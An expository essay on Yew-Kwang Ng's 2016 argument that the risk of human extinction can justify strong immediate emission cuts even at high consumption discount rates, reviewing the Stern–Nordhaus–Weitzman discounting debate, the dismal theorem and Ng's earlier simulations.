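# Yew-Kwang Ng's 2016 paper on human extinction and climate policy

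## How economists valued distant climate damage, 2006 to 2009

Yew-Kwang Ng, a welfare economist then at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, published *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) in *Global Policy* (volume 7, number 3, pages 315–322). He argued that most economists who study climate change weigh present against future consumption, and so leave out how cutting emissions affects the chance of human extinction. By extinction he meant the death of all humans with no successors, and the loss of all later human welfare. He argued that counting this effect may justify strong, immediate cuts even at a discount rate of about 5 per cent a year on future goods. He was joining a dispute over discounting that dates from 2006.

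### The Ramsey equation

Money spent on cutting emissions today prevents harm that would mostly arrive generations later. To compare the two, an economist needs an exchange rate between goods at different dates. The consumption discount rate, r, supplies it: it is the yearly rate at which future goods or income count for less than the same goods now. The disputants discussed r in terms of an equation that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

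r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by one per cent. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The remaining term, δ, is the discount rate on future welfare itself, regardless of how rich people are by then.

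If consumption is 1 today and grows at a yearly rate of g, it reaches e^(gt) after t years. An extra unit of goods is worth C^(−η) in welfare to someone who consumes C, so it is worth 1 today and e^(−ηgt) in year t. Discounting welfare at a yearly rate of δ multiplies this by e^(−δt), which gives e^(−(δ+ηg)t). This is equivalent to discounting the extra goods at a yearly rate of δ + ηg.

Economists disagree about what δ, the discount rate on welfare, should cover. Many include impatience and call δ the rate of pure time preference. In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, Ng (2018) discounts goods at r but welfare only at δ, and the only reason he accepts for discounting welfare is that people may not survive to enjoy it. He puts this uncertainty discount rate at 0.01 per cent or less.

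### Stern and his critics

The British government commissioned the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* from the economist Nicholas Stern. It recommended cutting emissions by about 3 per cent a year, starting almost immediately, to hold greenhouse gases near 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent. Most economists who had modelled the problem preferred to start with small cuts and make larger ones later. William Nordhaus, who had built DICE, a standard computer model of climate and the economy, traced the difference to Stern's near-zero discount rate in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006). Martin Weitzman agreed in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), and compared Stern's values with a "trio of twos" that he guessed most economists would accept.

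| Values | δ | η | g | r | $1 million due in 200 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review, base case | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $62,000 |
| Stern's δ and η, growth at 2% | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $15,700 |
| Nordhaus's DICE model | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $22 |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $9 |

At 5 per cent, close to the rate Ng accepts for goods, the million dollars is worth about $58 today. Even a permanent income of $10,000 a year, starting in year 201, is worth only $11.57 today at that rate, compared with roughly $44,000 at Stern's 1.4 per cent. At the higher rate, almost nothing that happens to the economy after two centuries can affect a decision made now.

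Weitzman tested the policy with a simple calculation in which the world gives up 1 per cent of output now to prevent damage worth 5 per cent of output in a hundred years. The benefit is 4.5 times the cost with Stern's values, but only about a tenth of the cost with the trio of twos. Stern's choice of η matters here as much as his δ. When η equals 1, the gap between r and g is exactly δ at any growth rate. Because Stern's δ is small, a given share of future output then counts for almost as much as the same share of present output.

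r can be high even when δ is tiny. Weitzman pointed out that δ at zero, η at 3 and growth at 2 per cent also give an r of 6 per cent. An economist can therefore give every generation's welfare equal weight and still discount future goods steeply, because future people will be rich. Ng's position needs this combination, which holds only while people keep getting richer. If climate damage left future people poorer than people today, g would be negative and the ηg term would raise the value of future goods.

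Weitzman thought Stern's δ paternalistic because it overrides the preference for the present that people show when they save and invest. He still thought some of Stern's conclusions might be right, for a different reason. He suggested that spending on climate is like buying insurance against a small chance of ruin.

### The dismal theorem

Two years later, Weitzman gave the insurance idea a mathematical form in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He started from 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaged naively, they gave about a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for the carbon that warming would release from permafrost and soils, and took as working figures a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance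 of more than 20°C, over two centuries or so. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He thought nobody could do much better, and his theory concerns the consequences of that uncertainty.

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and about two centuries from now. Present consumption is set to 1, while future consumption, C, is uncertain and measured after climate damage. Weitzman asked how much present consumption society would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Apart from a factor for time preference, the answer is the expected value of C^(−η), the marginal utility of future consumption.

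Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s. The average is then finite, and the Ramsey equation gains a final term for precaution: r = δ + ημ − ½η²s².

In practice nobody knows s, so an analyst has to infer it from a limited number of observations and average over all the values it might have. This averaging turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two curves look nearly the same in the middle, but the slight chance that the true spread is much wider than estimated makes extreme outcomes more likely. Far from the middle, the Student-t curve declines only as a power of the distance. This gives it a fat tail, in which outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow more extreme.

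Marginal utility rises steeply as consumption approaches zero. It grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, and this growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline in probability. Probability times marginal utility therefore grows without limit toward the worst outcomes, and the average is infinite. More data make the tail decline faster, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

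To get a usable number, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, at starvation, and tied it to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. If η is 2 and that value is a hundred times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 0.01 of present consumption. If civilisation is at stake and the value is a thousand times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 0.001. The dismal theorem states that as the value placed on survival rises and the minimum falls towards zero, the present price of a sure future unit of consumption rises without bound.

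A simple example shows how strongly expected marginal utility depends on the floor under consumption. If η stays at 2, marginal utility is 1/C². If future consumption is equally likely to take any value between a floor f and 1, the average of 1/C² is exactly 1/f, which is 100 for a floor of 0.01 and 1,000 for a floor of 0.001, compared with 1 today. With the higher floor, half of that average comes from outcomes between 0.01 and 0.02, which have a combined probability of about 1 per cent. The corresponding total utility is −1/C, which is −1 today and averages about −4.7 with the higher floor and −6.9 with the lower one. Lowering the floor therefore raises what society would pay for the first extra unit tenfold, but makes the prospect only modestly worse.

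### Objections and replies

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover most uncertain prospects. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, added that the theorem leaves out policy. An enormous expected loss can guide action only if some action would reduce it. If asteroids threatened unlimited harm and nothing could stop the worst ones, those would be irrelevant to what governments should do. Ng's 2016 paper depends on a similar distinction between extinction risks that a policy can lower and those it cannot.

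Nordhaus also thought the utility function was absurd when consumption was near zero. The function implied that a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a strike, even one in 10 to the power of a million. He preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus's remaining doubts concerned the tails. In a simplified version of the theorem, the probability of very low consumption falls off as C^k, and average marginal utility stays finite as long as k exceeds η − 1. (The even spread in the small case above has k at zero, so only the floor keeps the average finite.) To estimate k, Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated k at about 3, which meant η would have to reach 4 to produce an infinite average, beyond the range that economists normally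 observe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because his estimates dropped to about 2.3 for the worst declines and every case is a single country's disaster in a world where other economies kept working. He also used Antarctic ice cores to cap climate sensitivity at around 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, but this doesn't establish how much damage 12°C would do.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the first version. He wrote that bounding utility or cutting off the tail removes the infinity but leaves a large finite number whose size depends on where the analyst makes the cut. The small case behaves this way. Nordhaus used the same utility function in all his models, so its problems at the extremes counted against his results too. Weitzman also doubted that governments could wait, learn how bad things were and then correct course, because about 35 per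 cent of the carbon dioxide added to the air remains after a century and 20 per cent after a thousand years.

By 2013 there were many critiques. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) grouped them by whether they challenged the theorem's relevance to cost-benefit analysis, its fat tails, or its utility function.

Several economists had observed that an infinite price for the first unit of goods set aside for the future does not imply unlimited spending. If society can set goods aside with certainty, each unit raises the minimum that future people can have, so a finite transfer is enough. Millner accepted the mathematics but doubted that this certainty is available, because spending on abatement only changes the odds of different outcomes. He worked through a case in which damage grows with the square of temperature, as in DICE, and no affordable abatement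 thins the fat tail of a plausible warming distribution. Expected welfare then stays finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's proposed steeper damage curve, the limit is 1.15, and the usual value of η, 2, is above both limits.

The assumption of fat tails is less secure. Maximum entropy, another standard rule for representing ignorance, gives thin tails. In simple physical models, a very sensitive climate also warms very slowly, which limits how much warming is possible by any given date. But Millner noted that the usual damage functions still leave people something to consume when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite again.

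That left the utility function, on which he agreed with the critics. The theorem no longer holds if the function stays finite at zero consumption. Economists would still have to judge how bad a catastrophe is, and neither climate data nor market interest rates can settle that. Ng published his own objection to the theorem in 2011.

### Tail risk without fat tails

The case for insurance may hold without the theorem. Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that a significant chance of catastrophe, even a small one, is enough if averting it brings a large benefit. Quiggin gave a numerical example in *The importance of 'extremely unlikely' events*. He assumed a thin-tailed bell curve for climate sensitivity, centred on 3.5°C and trimmed at both ends, and computed the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. With greenhouse gases stabilised at 450 parts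 per million, median sensitivity implies a cost of about $40 a tonne, while the average over the whole curve is $116. The top tenth of sensitivities accounts for nearly half of that average, and the top 15 per cent for about three-fifths. High sensitivities contribute so much because several effects compound. Higher sensitivity means more warming, each further degree does more damage than the last, and people made poorer by the damage lose more welfare from each further dollar of loss. At 550 parts per million, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes account for 88 per cent of the cost, though Quiggin regards the figures at that level as unreliable.

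Discounting still affects damage estimates that include catastrophic risks, despite Weitzman's suggestion that the tail could overwhelm it. Simon Dietz ran the model used in the Stern Review with fat-tailed risks and capped losses at 99 per cent of consumption. Frank (2017) reports his estimates in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*. With gases stabilised at 550 parts per million, the average damage per tonne was $378 for δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, and $224 for δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 3. Both are several times the $43 that the US government obtained from the same model in 2010 at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, although the figures are not strictly comparable.

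Weitzman's consumption floor represents death, but the population in his model does not shrink. Millner observed that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge outcomes by average welfare, so a catastrophe appears as very low consumption, and the people who are never born because of it do not count. Under Millner's remedy, a life adds to the total only to the extent that its welfare exceeds a set level, and catastrophes receive less weight. Ng sums welfare across everyone who will ever live, so extinction would mean losing many centuries of welfare.

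## Ng's earlier papers, 1991 and 2011

Ng's objection to the dismal theorem rests on an argument he had made two decades earlier. *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious …* (Ng 1991) considers decisions about nuclear power, the environment and genetic engineering that might change humanity's chance of survival. Ng asked whether people should be very cautious about these decisions or extremely cautious, which would mean refusing any finite benefit that raises the risk of extinction even slightly. His answer depends on whether the welfare at stake is finite.

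### If future welfare were infinite

Ng measured the stakes by expected welfare, which is the welfare of each future year multiplied by the chance that people survive to enjoy it, summed over all years. Suppose that welfare is W a year today and grows at a yearly rate of i, while the yearly risk of extinction is δ. After t years, welfare has grown to We^(it) and the chance of survival has fallen to e^(−δt). If δ is greater than i, the sum comes to

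expected welfare = W / (δ − i)

If welfare grows at least as fast as δ, the sum is infinite.

Humanity's expected remaining lifetime in this model is 1/δ, which is 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and 10,000 years at 0.01 per cent, the rate Ng thought about right. The world's population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year when he wrote. If that growth could continue for ever, expected welfare would be infinite.

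Any added risk of extinction, however small, would then reduce expected welfare by an infinite amount, so no finite benefit could justify it. This would be true even if people today valued one unit of their own welfare as highly as a million units of future welfare. A millionth of infinity is still infinite, so they would have to act as if they were impartial. Ng considered letting them trade welfare directly against risk, for example by accepting a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction for some fixed gain. He found this inconsistent with the million-to-one rate, because they would be giving up an infinite amount of future welfare for a finite amount of their own. Other terms would leave both them and their descendants better off.

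The same difficulty arises in decision theory. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, noted that a lottery with infinite expected utility violates the axioms of expected utility theory, because even a tiny chance of playing it would be better than any prospect of finite value, whatever happened if it wasn't played. They proposed utility functions bounded above and below.

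Ng looked for his bound in physics and biology. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 20,000 years would multiply the population by more than 10 to the power of 86. Their bodies would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light-years, the farthest anyone could have travelled by then. Another 20,000 years would increase the reachable volume only eightfold, while the population would grow by the same factor again. Any steady growth rate, even 0.001 per cent a year, eventually becomes impossible for the same reason. Welfare per person has a limit too, because a brain can feel only so much. Genetic engineering might raise that limit a millionfold or a trillionfold, but beyond some point more happiness would need bigger brains, and so more matter.

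This shows that welfare can't grow exponentially for ever, but a finite total also requires that the yearly risk of extinction does not fall towards zero too fast. If it did, humanity would have some chance of lasting for ever, and even constant welfare would add up to infinity. Ng discussed a future in which people survive a dangerous thousand years and are fairly safe afterwards. He saw no strong reason to expect it, and assumed a constant risk partly because it made the mathematics easier. He also noted that a finite universe must eventually run down, but conceded that nobody knows whether the universe is a closed system.

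### The reply to Weitzman

*Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance* (Ng 2011) applied this argument to climate policy. In a footnote, Ng rejected Weitzman's most striking conclusions for two reasons. They require that expected welfare can be infinite, which he thought he had ruled out, and they don't account for people's need for some consumption to survive and have descendants. He restated the first reason more sharply in 2018, arguing that if the expected utility of the whole world is finite, no marginal utility can be infinite. He also thought infinite suffering was impossible, because the capacity to suffer is finite and suicide is an option.

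The 2018 version is mathematically wrong. Marginal utility is the slope of the utility function, and a function can be infinitely steep at a point without being infinitely high. For example, if utility is the square root of consumption, its slope is infinite at zero consumption, but utility is zero there and finite everywhere else. Arrow and Priebsch give another example. Millner points out that Kenneth Arrow showed in 1974 that expected utility theory can handle such functions, provided that average payoffs are finite.

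Ng is right that no policy can bring an infinite benefit if total welfare is finite. With the square-root function, for example, the first whole unit of consumption adds exactly one unit of utility, however steep the curve is at the start.

But a finite benefit can still justify an extreme sacrifice, depending on where the bound lies. Weitzman gives an example in which a catastrophe that would end all life has a probability of 0.005. Let λ stand for the value placed on survival, as a multiple of yearly consumption. With η at 2 and Weitzman's consumption floor, society would give up a share of its consumption equal to 0.005λ / (1 + 0.005λ) to remove the risk. This share is 83 per cent when λ is 1,000, as Weitzman reports. It is 33 per cent when λ is 100 and 98 per cent when λ is 10,000. Utility is bounded in all three cases, so Ng's finiteness argument doesn't show which value of λ is right.

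In Weitzman's model, λ equals the total utility of present consumption divided by its marginal utility. Ng thought economists needed to estimate this kind of ratio.

### Comparing marginal with total utility

Most climate economics compares the marginal utility of consumption today with its marginal utility later. When people act to reduce the risk of extinction, they still give up some consumption, valued at its marginal utility, but they protect all future welfare.

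The same comparison arises when one person pays for safety. Suppose someone's remaining life is worth a hundred times as much to them as a year's consumption, valued at its marginal utility. Giving up 1 per cent of a year's consumption is worthwhile if it lowers their risk of death by more than 0.01 percentage points. If their remaining life is worth a thousand times as much, the threshold is 0.001 points. For humanity, the total also includes the welfare of everyone who would live later if humanity survived. Economists who treat utility only as a ranking of preferences can't make this calculation, because it requires amounts of welfare.

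Ng described three ways to estimate the ratio, starting with a single life:

- observe what people pay for safety, such as the extra fare they accept to fly with a safer airline;
- ask a representative sample what they would pay;
- assume a plausible utility function and calculate what it implies.

Economists usually trust only the first method. Ng thought it had serious problems too, because nobody has experienced death, and evolution has probably made people fear it more than their own welfare would justify. Culture and religion also affect what people will pay. He recommended using all three methods together, with happiness surveys as a guide to the third.

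Ng drew two findings from happiness research published between 1974 and 2008. Once people have a moderate income, more money adds little to their happiness, especially across a whole society. People get used to what they have and compare themselves with others, so when everyone becomes richer, much of the benefit cancels out. Surveys also show that most people in most countries, including many poor ones, are well above neutral in happiness, with averages of 7 or more out of 10. If both findings are right, the marginal utility of consumption is low and the total utility of a life is high.

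Low marginal utility also weakens the usual case for cutting emissions. If people gain little from extra consumption once they are comfortable, η is high, and so is the discount rate on future consumption. Ng accepted this and thought that rates of 5 to 6 per cent were about right. He also thought that strong immediate action would be a mistake if consumption were all that mattered.

Ng cautioned that a correlation between income and happiness doesn't show how much happiness the income causes, and that surveys with a fixed scale may hide gains among people already near the top. He left estimating the ratio to others. His evidence suggests that survival is worth a lot compared with extra consumption, but it doesn't show whether λ is nearer 100 or 10,000.

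### The 2011 simulation

To show how the comparison could affect policy, Ng built a model with three periods: the next hundred years, the hundred years after that, and everything later. Consumption starts at 1, and η is 2. Utility is 1 − 1/C, which rises towards 1 as people get richer. A separate growth rate, α, covers population growth and technology that makes people happier at a given level of consumption. It is 1 per cent a year in the first period, 0.1 per cent in the second and 0.01 per cent in the third.

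Ng compared business as usual with two policies. The milder one slows consumption growth at first and speeds it up later, but leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. The stronger one also lowers that risk by 0.01 percentage points a year from year 100 on.

| | Business as usual | Milder cuts | Stronger cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth, years 0–100 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Consumption growth, years 100–200 | 1% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
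| Consumption growth after year 200 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Yearly extinction risk, years 0–100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Yearly extinction risk, years 100–200 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Yearly extinction risk after year 200 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Expected utility, years 0–100 | 107.88 | 92.50 | 88.80 |
| Expected utility, years 100–200 | 94.77 | 91.80 | 91.43 |
| Expected utility after year 200 | 3,208.87 | 3,211.33 | 4,834.04 |
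| Total | 3,411.52 | 3,395.63 | 5,014.27 |

The milder cuts make people slightly richer after year 200, but this adds only 2.46 units, because by then consumption is about 20 times its present level and utility is already within about 5 per cent of its ceiling. The gain doesn't make up for the 18 or so units lost in the first two centuries.

The stronger cuts bring a larger loss over the same two centuries, about 22 units, but raise the total by nearly half. By year 200 consumption is the same as under business as usual, so the whole long-run gain comes from survival. This gain follows from the 1991 formula, in which the long-run term is 1/(δ − α), apart from a small correction for consumption. Lowering δ from 0.04 to 0.03 per cent raises this term from 3,333 to 5,000.

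Ng called the model illustrative. He assumed the fall in risk and did not estimate how much any real policy would achieve. The assumption is generous, since elsewhere in the paper he puts the total yearly risk of extinction below 0.01 per cent. His other choices make the stronger cuts look less attractive. He left out their benefits in the first century, such as a cleaner environment and fewer disasters that kill millions without ending the species. With consumption at 1, his utility function also gives people today a welfare of zero, although the surveys he cites put them well above neutral. A higher starting level of welfare would make every extra year of survival worth more.

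The model also lets α stay at 0.01 per cent for ever, ten times the rate that Ng said in 1991 was impossible to sustain. If α instead falls to zero after year 200, his formulas still give a long-run gain of about 808 units, half the original figure but far more than the 22 lost.

### Errors in the second run

Ng ran the model again with higher values of α, to allow for advances such as brain stimulation and genetic engineering that might make future people much happier. He raised α to 1.5 per cent in the first period, 0.15 per cent in the second and 0.02 per cent after that. The printed results contain several errors.

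| | Business as usual | Milder cuts | Stronger cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed total | 3,458.45 | 3,316.75 | 9,860.98 |
| Sum of the printed parts | 3,457.45 | 3,436.75 | 9,970.98 |
| Recalculated from the appendix | 5,083.63 | 5,062.75 | 9,970.98 |

None of the three printed totals equals the sum of its parts. The first column's total doesn't match because the paper gives 151.34 for the first century, while the formula gives 152.34. The first two columns also have a larger error, because their long-run terms are the same as in the first run even though α after year 200 has doubled. They should be 4,834.04 and 4,837.33.

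The mistake inflates the benefit of the stronger cuts over business as usual from about 4,900 units to about 6,400. The corrected gain is still three times the gain in the first run, so Ng's conclusion holds: lowering the risk of extinction is worth more when welfare grows faster.

### How long the lower risk lasts

The stronger cuts permanently lower the annual risk from year 100 on. Ng did not test a temporary reduction, but his formulas make it easy to do so. If the risk is 0.02 per cent between years 100 and 200, as in his third case, and then returns to 0.04 per cent, humanity is about 1 per cent more likely to reach year 200. The future after that is worth 3,208.87 units, so the policy adds roughly 32 units and takes away about 22. The net gain is about 10 units, compared with 1,603 when the lower risk is permanent.

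The 32 units have to be added by hand because of a flaw in the appendix. Ng's formulas reset the weight on welfare to 1 at the start of each period, so they leave out both how likely people were to survive the earlier periods and how much α had raised welfare by then. Carrying the weights forward increases the gain from the temporary reduction to about 93 units and the loss to about 28. It hardly affects the original comparison, where the stronger cuts are still better by about half.

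In Ng's original model, permanently lowering the risk after year 200 by about 0.0002 percentage points a year would cover the cost of the stronger cuts, and he assumed a reduction fifty times as large. The result therefore depends much more on how long the reduction lasts than on its exact size. A policy might have a lasting effect if it prevented an irreversible change in the climate. The temporary case would be more realistic if the policy only delayed the danger, or if later generations would have removed the danger anyway. Ng's 2011 paper gives no evidence on which is more likely.

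## The 2016 paper: argument, conditions and policy advice

Five years after his simulation, Ng put the case to readers of a policy journal. In the abstract of *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, he argued from five premises:

1. Future goods should count for less than present goods, at a consumption discount rate of about 5 per cent a year.
2. Future welfare should count for less only because it may never come about.
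3. This uncertainty is 0.01 per cent a year or less, so even the far future matters.
4. Climate change may lead to human extinction, which would end all later welfare.
5. Cutting emissions lowers the chance of extinction.

He concluded that immediate and strong cuts may be justified despite the high discount rate on consumption.

In the first premise, Ng conceded the point on which critics had attacked Stern. At these rates, goods received in 200 years are worth less than 0.01 per cent of what the same goods are worth today, while welfare keeps 98 per cent of its value.

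Whether strong action is justified depends on how much a given sum would reduce the risk of extinction, which the premises don't specify. Suppose a year of everyone's welfare is worth twice a year's world consumption, valued at its marginal utility. If yearly welfare is constant and δ is 0.01 per cent, the expected future lasts 10,000 years and is worth 20,000 years of consumption. Giving up 1 per cent of one year's consumption would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in two million.

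Ng went further in a 2018 lecture that drew partly on the 2016 paper. He wrote that the benefits are many thousand times the costs over a very wide range of assumptions, and credited this result to the 2016 paper. In the example above, for the benefit to be 5,000 times the cost, spending the same 1 per cent of consumption would have to lower the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. In the 2011 simulation, the long-run gain was only about 70 times the loss.

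### The case for a low δ

Many of Stern's critics thought his δ of 0.1 per cent was too low. Ng argued in 2011 that it was at least ten times too high, because he read it purely as the yearly chance of extinction. He calculated humanity's chance of surviving for various periods at each rate.

| Yearly risk (δ) | 100 years | 1,000 years | 5,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | near zero | near zero |
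| 0.1% | 90.48% | 36.77% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99.005% | 90.48% | 60.65% | 36.79% |

If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, humanity has nearly a one-in-ten chance of dying out within a century and is almost certain to be gone within 5,000 years. Ng found this far too pessimistic. The assumed rate greatly affects the value of reducing the risk. A policy that permanently lowered the yearly risk by 0.001 percentage points would add about 10 years to humanity's expected survival if the risk started at 0.1 per cent, but about 1,100 years if it started at 0.01 per cent.

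Each person's yearly risk of death is much higher than this, but it doesn't belong in δ. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show why in *The Paradox of Doom*, using a model in which births replace deaths. Someone planning for the whole population can then ignore individual deaths and discount only for extinction, which births can't offset.

Ng cited an estimate from the fossil record that vertebrate species last 2 to 4 million years on average, and invertebrate species 4 to 6 million. Widespread species that can live in many habitats, as humans can, usually last longer. Some species disappear only by evolving into others, which Ng did not count as extinction.

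A lifespan of 2 million years implies a yearly risk of 0.00005 per cent, 200 times lower than Ng's upper limit for δ. But fossils are evidence only about dangers that earlier species faced, and Ng accepted that modern technology may have raised the risk. He thought people would probably cope with climate change, even if imperfectly, unless they persisted with business as usual. His low δ therefore depends on people taking some of the action he recommended.

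The estimate for natural risks now has firmer support. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to calculate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or 0.007 per cent, and probably below 1 in 87,000. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. They could not set a similar limit for nuclear war, biological weapons or man-made climate change, because our ancestors never faced these risks.

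However, past survival may be a misleading guide. Only survivors can study their own history, so even an extremely lucky species might find that it had a long record of survival. In a 2011 footnote, Ng accepted that the record may need some qualification, but he thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom had overstated the problem by writing that past success gives no ground for expecting future success.

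Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how large the bias could be. They assumed that early humans had to pass some step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their past. If this step takes a million years on average, but the risk of extinction is so high that a species typically lasts only a thousand, the few species that pass it will have done so unusually early. They will therefore look back on about a thousand years of history rather than 200,000. If the step is a single chance event, the bias raises the upper limit on extinction risk only from about 0.007 to 0.008 per cent a year, however slow the step is. The reasoning fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, because every surviving species would then have a long history, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this implausible.

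The Fermi paradox raises a different objection. The galaxy has many billions of stars and planets, so other civilisations should have arisen and some should have reached Earth. If none has, perhaps most civilisations die out soon after reaching humanity's present stage, which would mean δ is high now. Ng answered in 2018 that the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light. Most visitors would need tens of thousands or even millions of years to reach Earth, so few could have arrived during the lifetime of *Homo sapiens*. He added that some may have come already.

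This answer is weak because the travellers could have set out long ago. Earth is about four and a half billion years old, and a civilisation that set out ten million years ago at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy well before now. A better answer is that intelligent life may be rare, in which case we can infer little about δ from the absence of visitors. Ng also argued that δ can stay small if people act responsibly over the next century or two, especially once they settle other planets. In 1991 he had seen no strong reason to expect a future much like this, in which a dangerous period gives way to relative safety.

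The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that someone who finds Stern's and Ng's figures equally credible should use a rate much closer to Ng's. The expected future is 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 at Ng's. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.018 per cent.

### When greater danger weakens the case

In the 2016 abstract, Ng called it unexpected that a higher chance of extinction may make people either more or less willing to reduce that chance. In 2011 he had taken a simpler view, which he illustrated with a house threatened by bushfire. A greater threat gives the owner less reason to redecorate, because the new interior may burn, but more reason to clear the ground outside, because this makes the house less likely to burn.

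For any policy, the total risk of extinction has two parts: background risk, which the policy can't change, and reducible risk, which it can. For climate policy, asteroid impacts are background risk, and so is nuclear war, except where climate change makes war more likely. A higher background risk weakens the case for every sacrifice for the future, but a higher reducible risk should strengthen the case for reducing it, as in the bushfire example.

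Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will grow more impatient, and so invest less in preventing it. In their model, no investment can change the risk, so all of it is background risk. They allow an exception if people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk, which is the situation Ng had in mind.

The bushfire comparison leaves out a second effect. If the danger is severe, the house may burn down despite the clearing, so the clearing protects fewer years of use. Ng acknowledged in 2018 that the two effects work in opposite directions and that either may be larger. He had worked out the precise conditions for each case in the 2016 paper. The following illustration, which is not Ng's, shows how both results can arise.

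If yearly welfare is constant, humanity's expected future is 1/(e + a) years, where e is the yearly background risk and a is the yearly reducible risk. The table compares three permanent reductions in a, with e set at 0.01 per cent.

| Reducible risk (a) | Expected future, in years | Years added by cutting a by a tenth | Years added by cutting a by 0.001 points | Years added by removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
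| 0.005% | 6,667 | 230 | 476 | 3,333 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 263 | 263 | 5,000 |
| 0.04% | 2,000 | 174 | 41 | 8,000 |

If a policy removes a small fraction f of the reducible risk a, the gain is roughly fa/(e + a)². The total risk, e + a, is squared because it lowers both the chance that people survive long enough to benefit and the value of what follows. A higher a means more risk to remove but less future to protect. The gain rises with a until a equals e, then falls.

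The turning point rises with the size of the proportional cut, f, and equals e/√(1 − f). Halving the risk, for instance, is worth most when a is about 1.4 times e. Removing the risk entirely is always worth more when the danger is greater, as the bushfire comparison suggests. A policy that can only take a fixed number of percentage points off the risk is always worth less when the danger is greater.

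Thorstad (2023) derived a formula of the same form in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* and applied it to a hypothetical $250 billion biosecurity programme that would permanently cut biological extinction risk by 1 per cent. On one set of estimates, each extra year of life costs $18 to $50 if humanity's total risk is 1 per cent a century, but $7,100 to $20,000 if it is 20 per cent. The twentyfold increase in total risk makes the programme about 400 times less cost-effective. If the programme lowers the risk for only one century, the same increase in total risk raises the cost about twentyfold, from between $1,800 and $5,000 to between $35,000 and $100,000.

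Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* covers policies that reduce all extinction risk together, including any background risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth about 56 centuries of welfare if the risk starts at 0.2 per cent a century, but only about half a century if it starts at 20 per cent. If the cut lasts for one century, it is worth a tenth of a century's welfare at any starting level, because a higher starting risk makes the cut larger but the expected future shorter, and these two effects cancel exactly.

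These results all depend on a danger that recurs. If humanity instead faces a single danger that causes extinction with probability p, and afterwards only the background risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the expected future is about 10,000 × (1 − p) years. Lowering p by one percentage point then adds 100 years, whether p falls from 2 to 1 per cent or from 50 to 49. Cutting p by a tenth of its value adds more years the higher p is, so Ng's original intuition holds in this case.

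It is unclear which case climate change resembles. In his 2011 simulation, Ng treated it as a lasting addition to the yearly risk, but in 2018 he wrote of a threat that people might get past within a century or two.

### Taxes, permits and growth

In the 2016 abstract, Ng recommends immediate and strong environmental protection, including cuts in greenhouse gases. His more specific proposals come from the 2018 lecture.

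In the 2016 paper, Ng started from the standard remedy of taxing each unit of emissions according to the harm it does. Economists find this harm hard to estimate, even without considering a small chance of extinction. Ng proposed that in most cases governments should set the tax at least as high as the marginal cost of abatement, which is the cost of removing one more unit of pollution. If a unit is worth removing, the harm it does must be at least as large as the cost of removing it.

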